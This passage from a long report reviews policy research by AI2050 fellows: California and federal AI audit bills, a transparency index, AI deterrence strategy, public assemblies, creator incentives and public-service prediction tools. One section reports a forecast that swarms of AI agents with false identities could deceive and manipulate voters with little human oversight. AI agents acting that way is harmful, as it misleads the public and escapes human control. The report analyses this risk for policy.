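| Virginia HB 797 | No | Not yet; orders a study of licensing | Law |
| Great American AI Act | Yes, twice a year | Yes | Discussion draft, June 2026 |

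The federal draft is the closest of these to a regulatory market. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it in June 2026. A federal centre would license verifiers, read their audits and discipline those that broke the rules. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the draft would also freeze state laws on AI development for three years, and it drew opposition from House Democrats within hours. It does not appear to have become law by December 2026.

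In October 2026, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had been circulating a rival bill in Congress that would not require evaluators to have a licence. The government could block a model only by convincing a court that catastrophe was imminent. This is surprising because Anthropic, Clark's employer, had suggested in June that governments explore licensing evaluators and arrange pooled funding to keep them independent. Without licences, the government could not revoke a lenient evaluator's licence, which is the main safeguard in Hadfield and Clark's design. Anthropic said it would rewrite a different part of the bill, the part that would override some state laws.

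Who pays for assessments remains a problem in practice. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reported that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face using credits OpenAI had paid for, even though OpenAI's AI was involved in the attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they chose. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

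Hadfield's influence on these bills is plausible but hard to document. She says on her website that the Great American AI Act includes elements of regulatory markets and that she works on policy with Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, described an earlier version of SB 813 in terms close to hers, with the state setting outcomes and accredited experts checking whether AI systems achieve them. However, SB 813 cites no research, and Hadfield's own account of her influence does not count as a documented policy link.

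### Fellows on opposite sides of SB 1047

California had tried to require audits before. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and commission a yearly outside audit. The state could have sued developers whose failure to take reasonable care led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

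Two AI2050 fellows took opposite sides on the bill. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks directs, co-sponsored it. Supporters argued that the companies best able to foresee a catastrophe should have to take precautions against it, and that leading developers had already promised to do much of what the bill required. Developers can break such promises with little consequence when a competitor is about to release a better model, whereas a law binds them all at once.

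Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, opposed the bill in an article for Fortune in August 2024. She argued that developers cannot predict every misuse of their models, so liability would make them reluctant to release models openly. Universities and small companies that build on open models would then suffer most. She also pointed out that it did nothing about existing harms such as bias and deepfakes.

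Her point about liability was stronger than her worry about the shutdown rule, which by then no longer applied to copies outside the developer's control. A developer cannot take back a model it has published, and may prefer not to publish if a court could later find its precautions inadequate. But the bill would have applied to very few developers, and no university could afford to train a model large enough to be covered.

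Both fellows had business interests in the subject. Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, which sells AI safety testing, and gave up his stake after critics pointed it out. Li had co-founded World Labs, an AI company whose investors included Andreessen Horowitz, a firm that campaigned against the bill.

Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it imposed strict standards on models because of their size, without enough regard for whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. He then asked Li, Cuéllar and the computer scientist Jennifer Chayes to lead an expert group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Without endorsing any bill, the report recommended that developers disclose more about safety and report serious incidents, that the law protect employees who raise concerns, and that outsiders be able to assess models.

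Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and addressed the first three of these. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. The law protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Its opening findings refer to the expert group, which documents a link between Li and the policy. Legislators removed an earlier version's requirement for annual outside audits, and they again avoided a mandate with SB 813.

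SB 53 omits the liability for catastrophes that Li had opposed, but it requires some of the safety planning that Hendrycks's organisation wanted. It relies on the idea that companies will behave better if outsiders can see their plans, but without audits, outsiders have limited means of checking whether companies follow those plans.

### What companies disclose by choice

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* measures how much developers disclose, using 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. The indicators cover how a company built its model (including data, labour and computing power), the model's abilities and risks, and how people use it. Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist who became a senior fellow in 2022, worked on all three editions between 2023 and 2025, the first of which came out during his award. Because the index measures openness rather than safety, a company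 that discloses that its model is dangerous could still score highly.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 (Meta) | 12 (Amazon) |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 (BigCode project) | 33 (Adept) |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 (IBM) | 14 (xAI and Midjourney) |

Scores rose in 2024, when the researchers began asking companies to submit reports instead of relying on what they could find. A public ranking can evidently get companies to release information. The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because Wan, Klyman and colleagues revised the indicators for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and the set of companies changed. Even so, an average of 40 is low after three rounds of public comparison, and companies were still most secretive about training data, computing power and their models' effects on society.

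IBM scored 95 on the index, so a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. However, IBM sells mostly to other businesses, which may value openness more than the public does. Voluntary disclosure seems to work where it helps sales. The California report cited the index as evidence of how little companies reveal, but SB 53 requires disclosure mainly about catastrophic risks and does not cover most of the index's subjects.

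### Two views of rivalry between states

A common objection to all such laws is that they would slow American companies and let China win a race in AI. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks people who talk of a race usually have the wrong goal in mind. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a country gains lasting economic power more by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy than by inventing it first. The book appeared after he became a fellow in 2023, but it grew out of his earlier doctoral research.

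Ding compares three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in new fields such as chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain because American firms adopted machinery across many industries. In the late twentieth century, Japan led in consumer electronics and parts of the semiconductor industry but never overtook the United States, where computers spread more widely. In his account, the difference came from institutions that trained large numbers of ordinary engineers, rather than from a few brilliant inventors. For AI, this implies spending more on training and adoption and worrying less about which country currently has the best model. Ding made a similar case to the Senate Intelligence Committee in September 2023.

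The main objection is that AI may not behave like electricity or computers, which took decades to spread and did not improve themselves. If AI can do much of the research that produces better AI, a lead of a few months could grow before diffusion has time to matter. A country might also gain a military advantage without spreading AI through its economy. Ding's three historical cases cannot rule out either possibility, although people have often believed that a new technology would break the old pattern.

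*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) starts from the opposite assumption. Hendrycks wrote it with Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who at the time ran Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers and the US military. They argue that a state with AI far more capable than people could use it to dominate other states, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore try to stop a state before it built such AI. They could spy on its projects, sabotage its training runs and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres.

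Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. No state would gain from racing for dominance, since each could expect sabotage. They want governments to make the threat more stable by agreeing on what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities. They also propose keeping advanced chips and models away from terrorists, and making more chips domestically. They oppose a secret American crash programme because they think it would alarm China and invite sabotage.

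The main objection to the nuclear analogy is that deterrence depends on recognising a threat, which is harder with AI. A missile launch is unmistakable, but nobody knows which training run would produce a dominant AI, and a dangerous project may look much like a commercial one. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND raised doubts of this kind in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A state might attack too early, out of fear, or too late, after its rival had moved the work to hidden or protected sites. Sabotage is also a weaker threat than nuclear retaliation, because it may only delay a project.

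Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has always involved uncertainty, and that states will be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anyone writes a strategy for it. Their reply gives a good reason to plan for sabotage, but it does not show that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace. If Ding is right, the threat also rests on an exaggerated idea of what the first state to build such an AI would gain. A government could still start a war over AI because its leaders believed in that advantage.

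## Public deliberation, online information and fair decisions

Legislators, companies and academics argued over California's AI bills, while ordinary residents had little say. Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at Syracuse University who became a fellow in 2022, studies what the public wants from AI policy and has tried a more thorough way to find out. Other fellows study what people see online and how public services choose whom to help.

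### What surveys can show

In 2018, Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults how much they supported or opposed the development of AI. About 41% supported it, and fewer opposed it. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes a later project that asked Americans the same question every week. Over 82 weeks, the average answer never fell below the midpoint of the scale, so mild support seems fairly steady.

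It is harder to say what people are supporting. GovAI, the research centre that published the 2018 survey, warns in *What does the public think about AI* that results depend heavily on the wording of questions, the sample and the timing. Zhang also worries that many people lack the technical and legal knowledge to judge how government should regulate AI, as she explained in Maxwell School's *Maxwell Professor Joins First Cohort of AI2050 Early Career Fellows* (2022). People can still answer survey questions about issues they have never considered, such as who should pay when a medical algorithm gets a diagnosis wrong.

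Adding a little information to a questionnaire may not lead people to reconsider their answers. The Maxwell School's page *Baobao Zhang* lists a 2024 talk on her finding that messages about how soon AI might advance did not change people's policy preferences. Those preferences may be firm, or a short message may be too little to make people think again.

### The 2023 public assembly

In October 2023, Zhang and the Center for New Democratic Processes, a non-profit, held a public assembly on high-risk AI. A public assembly is a group of residents, chosen to resemble the population, who hear from experts, deliberate and make recommendations. According to Syracuse University's *Public Voices Fellowship Supports Maxwell Professor's AI Research* (2023), Zhang's two-year, $200,000 AI2050 grant supported the assembly.

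She told Schmidt Sciences that she planned to send a recruitment survey to a large random sample of adults. An algorithm would then select participants from the volunteers, balancing equal chances of selection against how closely the group matched the population in gender, race and region. Participants would receive a stipend for 40 hours of work and help with laptops, internet access and childcare.

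*Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) describes a public deliberation in which forty people from 21 states met by video over eight days. They heard from eight computer scientists and AI ethicists, and considered the use of AI in health care, online search, face recognition and public administration. They discussed how to assess the risks of these uses, what counts as harm, and who is responsible when something goes wrong.

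Participants thought that people who misuse AI bear some responsibility, but more of them wanted to hold developers and the organisations that deploy it accountable. Most wanted government agencies and courts, not developers, to decide who is at fault. They also agreed that an AI system that violates people's rights does serious harm even if its output is "technically correct".

The evidence that the assembly changed anyone's mind is weak. Zhang planned to survey participants before and after, but the result she highlights is that nearly all of them felt informed enough at the end to explain AI to someone else. That measures their confidence, which may not match their understanding. Without a comparison group, it is also hard to separate the assembly's effect from that of constant news coverage of AI that year.

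Later deliberations show how to do this better. In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss Colorado's AI law, and compared them with 340 people who did not take part. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes another controlled experiment, on the use of AI in placing refugees, welfare-to-work programmes and parole. Participants became more supportive of these uses as they learned about them, so deliberation does not always make people more cautious. The result may depend on which experts and cases the organisers choose.

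### Forty people or two thousand

An assembly of 40 people is a poor way to measure how many people hold an opinion. If 60% of its members back a rule, support among similar people could be anywhere from about 45% to 75% because of chance alone. For a survey of 2,000, the margin of error is about two points either way. People who volunteer for 40 hours of discussion probably also differ from those who don't, even when the two groups are matched by gender, race and region.

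The assembly's strength is that participants can raise points the researchers did not think to ask about. A survey would have revealed their view about "technically correct" systems only if it had listed that view as an option. Participants can also hear objections and answer them, so an official learns which arguments they still accept after discussion. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a general trade-off in which small groups can deliberate in depth but represent fewer people, while referendums and public comment periods reach many people with little depth.

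Even a perfectly representative assembly would show only what the public might think after a week of study. Most voters will never study the issue that much, so a legislator who adopts the assembly's recommendations may still anger the public. Surveys are better for predicting that reaction, and assemblies are better for finding out whether it would last if people knew more.

No official body appears to have used the results, and no law or official report seems to cite the assembly. The team launched its report at Brookings in December 2023 and briefed staff of the Congressional AI Caucus the same month, according to the Maxwell School. Zhang had hoped that the agencies President Biden asked to regulate AI would hold their own assemblies. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

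### Paying creators for what others don't make

Most people learn about public questions from online material. Haifeng Xu, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago and a 2023 fellow, builds mathematical models of people's reasons for producing that material. He told Schmidt Sciences that companies tend to give each team one step of a platform to improve, whereas academics can study the whole system.

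*Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* (2023), by Fan Yao, Xu and colleagues, shows how a sensible way of paying creators can leave many users with nothing they want. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a platform has 100 users, of whom 70 want football videos, 20 want cooking and 10 want chess. Three equally good creators each choose one subject. The platform pays $1 per viewer, and creators who choose the same subject split its viewers equally.

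1. If all three make football videos, each earns about $23.
2. A creator who switched to cooking would earn $20, and one who switched to chess would earn $10, so nobody switches.
3. If the creators had started with one subject each, the cooking and chess creators would have moved to football to earn more. Either way, 30 users end up with nothing.
4. Suppose the platform instead pays creators for what users would lose if they left. Three football creators would now earn nothing, because the other two could serve all the football fans.
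5. One creator moves to cooking and earns $20, another moves to chess and earns $10, and the third earns $70 from football. Every user now has something to watch, and no creator gains by moving.

Yao, Xu and colleagues proved that the problem affects a whole class of common payment schemes that reward better content and never reduce the total payout when content improves. Such schemes can lose a fixed fraction of the potential benefit to users. Their alternative, like the fourth step, pays less to creators who duplicate existing content.

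The proof holds only under the model's assumptions. Real creators can't quickly switch from football to chess, and one whose pay collapses because an equally good rival has appeared may quit. Platforms funded by advertising may prefer content that keeps people watching to content that serves them best. Users' tastes stay fixed in the example, whereas Danks expects AI to change what people value.

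Generative AI competes with human creators and can produce content at very low cost. *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (2024), by Yao, Xu and colleagues, models a contest in which people and an AI system spend effort to win an audience. In the model, the two can reach a stable balance where both keep producing. This result comes from theory and simulation, so it shows that coexistence is possible, but not that it is likely on any actual platform.

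The 2024 study counts as funded work because it clearly fits the project that AI2050 Fellow *Haifeng Xu* describes, on how generative AI affects creators and what they produce. The 2023 study came out before Schmidt Sciences announced his award. Neither study appears to have a documented link to policy.

### AI swarms and democracy

Unlike the creators in Xu's research, who want an audience for its own sake, propagandists want to change what their audience believes. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* with at least twenty others, and *Science* published it in January 2026. The paper uses "swarm" to mean a group of AI agents that keep up lasting false identities, coordinate with each other, and adjust to people's reactions with little human supervision.

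The article is a policy forum piece and contains no new experiment. It relies on other research showing that language models can write persuasive political messages and that governments already run networks of fake accounts. It predicts that swarms will combine the two to make fringe opinions look popular, harass opponents, and fill the web with text that later AI models learn from.

Past campaigns give a reason to doubt this forecast. Eady and colleagues (2023) studied Russian accounts on Twitter during the 2016 US election and found that 1% of users received 70% of the exposure. They found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. But that campaign relied on paid staff, who could not hold thousands of personal conversations at once, so its failure is weak evidence of what a swarm could do. A swarm would still have to get people's attention, and generating text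 easily does not guarantee that. The forecast is plausible, but nobody has shown that a swarm has changed an election.

The article's remedies include constant monitoring for coordinated accounts, ways to verify that a user is human, and an independent observatory to share evidence of attacks. Swarms would be a particular problem for public comment periods, where one operator could pose as thousands of citizens. An assembly like Zhang's would be much harder to infiltrate, because the organisers choose the participants and see them on video.

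AI2050 can claim little credit for the article, because a draft circulated in mid-2025, months before the programme announced Song's award. No official text appears to cite the article as the basis for a rule.

### A better predictor or more places

Many public services cannot help everyone who might need them. An allocation system uses predictions about people to decide who receives a scarce service, such as job training or extra tutoring. Agencies usually try to improve such a system by making its predictions more accurate. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) asked whether agencies would do better to spend the money on serving more people.

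In an invented example, a town has 1,000 jobseekers and a support programme with 100 places. The town wants to give as many places as possible to the 100 people who will be unemployed longest. The results follow from the paper's simplest model, in which outcomes and errors have a bell-shaped distribution. Accuracy here means R², the share of the variation in people's outcomes that the predictor explains.

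| How the town fills its places | Places | Worst-off people reached |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Predictor with 5% accuracy | 100 | 18 of 100 |
| Predictor with 15% accuracy | 100 | 26 of 100 |
| Predictor with 20% accuracy | 100 | 29 of 100 |
| Predictor with 15% accuracy | 150 | 35 of 100 |

A poor predictor is much better than a lottery, but further improvements help less. If the town already has the 15% predictor, raising its accuracy by five points reaches three more people, while adding places for another 5% of jobseekers reaches nine more. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call the ratio of the second gain to the first the prediction-access ratio, which here is three. The extra places are better value if they cost less than three times as much as the improved predictor. If the improvement would cost $20,000, the town should buy the 50 places at $1,000 each but not at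 $1,500.

In their mathematical model, better accuracy becomes very valuable again when prediction is nearly perfect, if there are exactly enough places for everyone in need. Most real systems are somewhere between a lottery and that point. In that range, more capacity tends to help more than small gains in accuracy, but agencies often pursue the small gains.

The German data broadly fit the model. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues used administrative records on 274,515 jobseekers, training a predictor on people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011 and testing it on people who became unemployed in 2015. Its R² was 0.15, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. About 15% of spells of unemployment lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. An agency that saw the 10% of jobseekers with the worst predicted outcomes would reach 28% of the long-term unemployed,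 and one that saw 25% would reach 56%. To reach three quarters, it would have to see roughly 40% of jobseekers.

They also tried a far simpler predictor, a four-level decision tree that fits on a sheet of paper. It reached 1% to 8% fewer of the people at risk. For many agencies that would be a good trade, because caseworkers could explain the tree to a jobseeker and the agency could spend the savings on seeing more people.

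The ratio is only a partial guide, because it compares a point of accuracy with a point of capacity, and the two can differ greatly in cost. Seeing another 10% of a country's jobseekers may require thousands of caseworkers, while a new source of data might be cheap. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues acknowledge this and leave each agency to supply its own costs. They also count someone as reached once the agency has selected them, so the calculation does not measure whether the help works.

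### Wisconsin's dropout predictions

Perdomo examined whether help works in an earlier study with Tolani Britton, Moritz Hardt and Rediet Abebe, *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023). In 2012, Wisconsin introduced a system that predicts which pupils are at risk of not graduating, so that schools can help them in time. The researchers used nearly a decade of its data to compare pupils who scored just above or just below the cut-off for a warning, since these pupils should otherwise be much alike.

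The system accurately ranked pupils by risk. Its warnings may have raised graduation rates by a few percentage points, but the data were also consistent with no effect. Accurate predictions help pupils only if schools have support to offer, such as tutoring.

The researchers then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual predictions. Pupils who drop out are concentrated in certain schools and districts, and a pupil's score mostly reflects where they go to school. The researchers argue that the state could target help about as efficiently by choosing schools and districts, without scoring any child. That would also avoid telling teachers that a particular pupil is likely to fail. But a struggling pupil at a successful school might get no help.

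Both studies predate Perdomo's award. His AI2050 project continues this line of research and, according to AI2050's *Juan Carlos Perdomo*, will put it into practice with government agencies. His university says his research changed practice at Wisconsin's education department, but no public document from the department appears to confirm this, so neither study has a documented link to policy.

### Whether a tool predicts the right thing

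Accuracy is of little use if a tool predicts the wrong outcome. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, by Berkeley computer scientist and 2023 fellow Amanda Coston and her colleagues, was published before her award. It provides questions for an agency to answer before it adopts a tool. Does the outcome in the data match what the agency cares about? Do the people in the data resemble those the agency will use the tool on?

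A child-protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, estimated how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years of a call to the authorities. The county wants to know whether the child is in danger, but nobody records danger directly. Placement in foster care depends partly on how closely officials watch a family, and they tend to watch poor families more. The tool could therefore predict placements very well and still direct investigators to the wrong homes.

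A similar problem could arise with the German data. Days out of work are a reasonable measure of hardship, but some jobseekers in the records received training that helped them find work sooner. A predictor trained on these records may rate similar jobseekers as low-risk, so they would get no help. Outsiders can check for such problems only if they have details of the tool's data and design. Developers often don't disclose these, as the transparency index found for AI companies.

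Emma Pierson, also a Berkeley computer scientist and 2023 fellow, has studied whether predictors should include race. Older equations for judging lung tests assumed that Black people normally have lower lung capacity, so the same reading could count as healthy in a Black patient and impaired in a white one. Diao, Pierson and colleagues (2024), in *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations*, calculated what would happen if American doctors switched to equations without race. The new equations predicted later illness and death about as well as the older ones, but one category of lung impairment would become 141% more common among Black patients. Disability payments to Black veterans could rise by more than $1 billion a year, while those to white veterans could fall by about $500 million.

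Another of Pierson's studies suggests that removing race from a medical algorithm can disadvantage Black patients. Anna Zink, Ziad Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) used data on 77,836 adults to predict bowel cancer. Family history predicted the disease less well for Black participants, probably because their family history records were less reliable. An algorithm without race underestimated their risk. Including race corrected this and put more Black participants in the high-risk group, which could give more of them access to screening.

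Whether race belongs in an algorithm depends on what race stands for in it. The lung equations treated a racial difference as normal when it may come from poor living conditions. In the cancer algorithm, race made up for poor records, and better records would be a better solution. Both studies came out during Pierson's award. Neither has a clear link to policy, and the American Thoracic Society had already recommended lung equations without race in 2023.

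### Decisions that should stay with humans

All these studies judge a decision by its results. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), John Tasioulas, a philosopher at the University of Oxford and a 2022 senior fellow, argues that people also have reason to care about how others reach decisions about them. Unlike a human judge, a machine cannot take responsibility for a sentence or live under the same law as the defendant, even if it would have chosen the same sentence. The essay appeared in an issue of the journal *Daedalus* that Manyika edited, too early for AI2050 to have contributed much to it.

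In *Autonomised Harming* (2023), which also came before her award, the philosopher and 2023 fellow Linda Eggert considers self-driving cars and weapons that select their own targets. Moral theories appeal to rights and duties to explain when one person may harm another, but a machine has neither. If a soldier must hold fire when a target may be a civilian, it is unclear who has that duty once a weapon makes the choice.

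The strongest reply is that requiring a human decision-maker harms people when the human decides worse than a machine would. Judges and officials can be tired, inconsistent and prejudiced, and a person wrongly sent to prison gains little from knowing that a human was responsible. If a machine made half as many mistakes, insisting on a human would mean accepting the extra mistakes for the sake of a principle. People can also remain responsible when a machine decides, since they choose the system, set its goals and can hear appeals.

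This reply is more convincing for decisions like criminal sentencing than for ones like offering job training. A criminal sentence publicly condemns a person, so it matters who delivers it and whether they can answer for it. Job training involves no such condemnation, and most jobseekers would presumably prefer the method that finds more of the people who need it. Neither philosopher's argument appears to have a documented link to policy. European data protection law has limited fully automated decisions since 2018, before either of them became a fellow.

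Laws of that kind usually try to keep a human involved by having an official review the machine's recommendations. In a system like the German one, that would protect the wrong people, because jobseekers whom the predictor selects already meet a caseworker, who can correct a mistake after one interview. Those who are not selected never meet a caseworker, and when there is capacity for only 10% of jobseekers, they include 72% of the people who will be out of work for more than a year. For them, a right to a human decision would have to include a way to request an interview without being selected by the algorithm.
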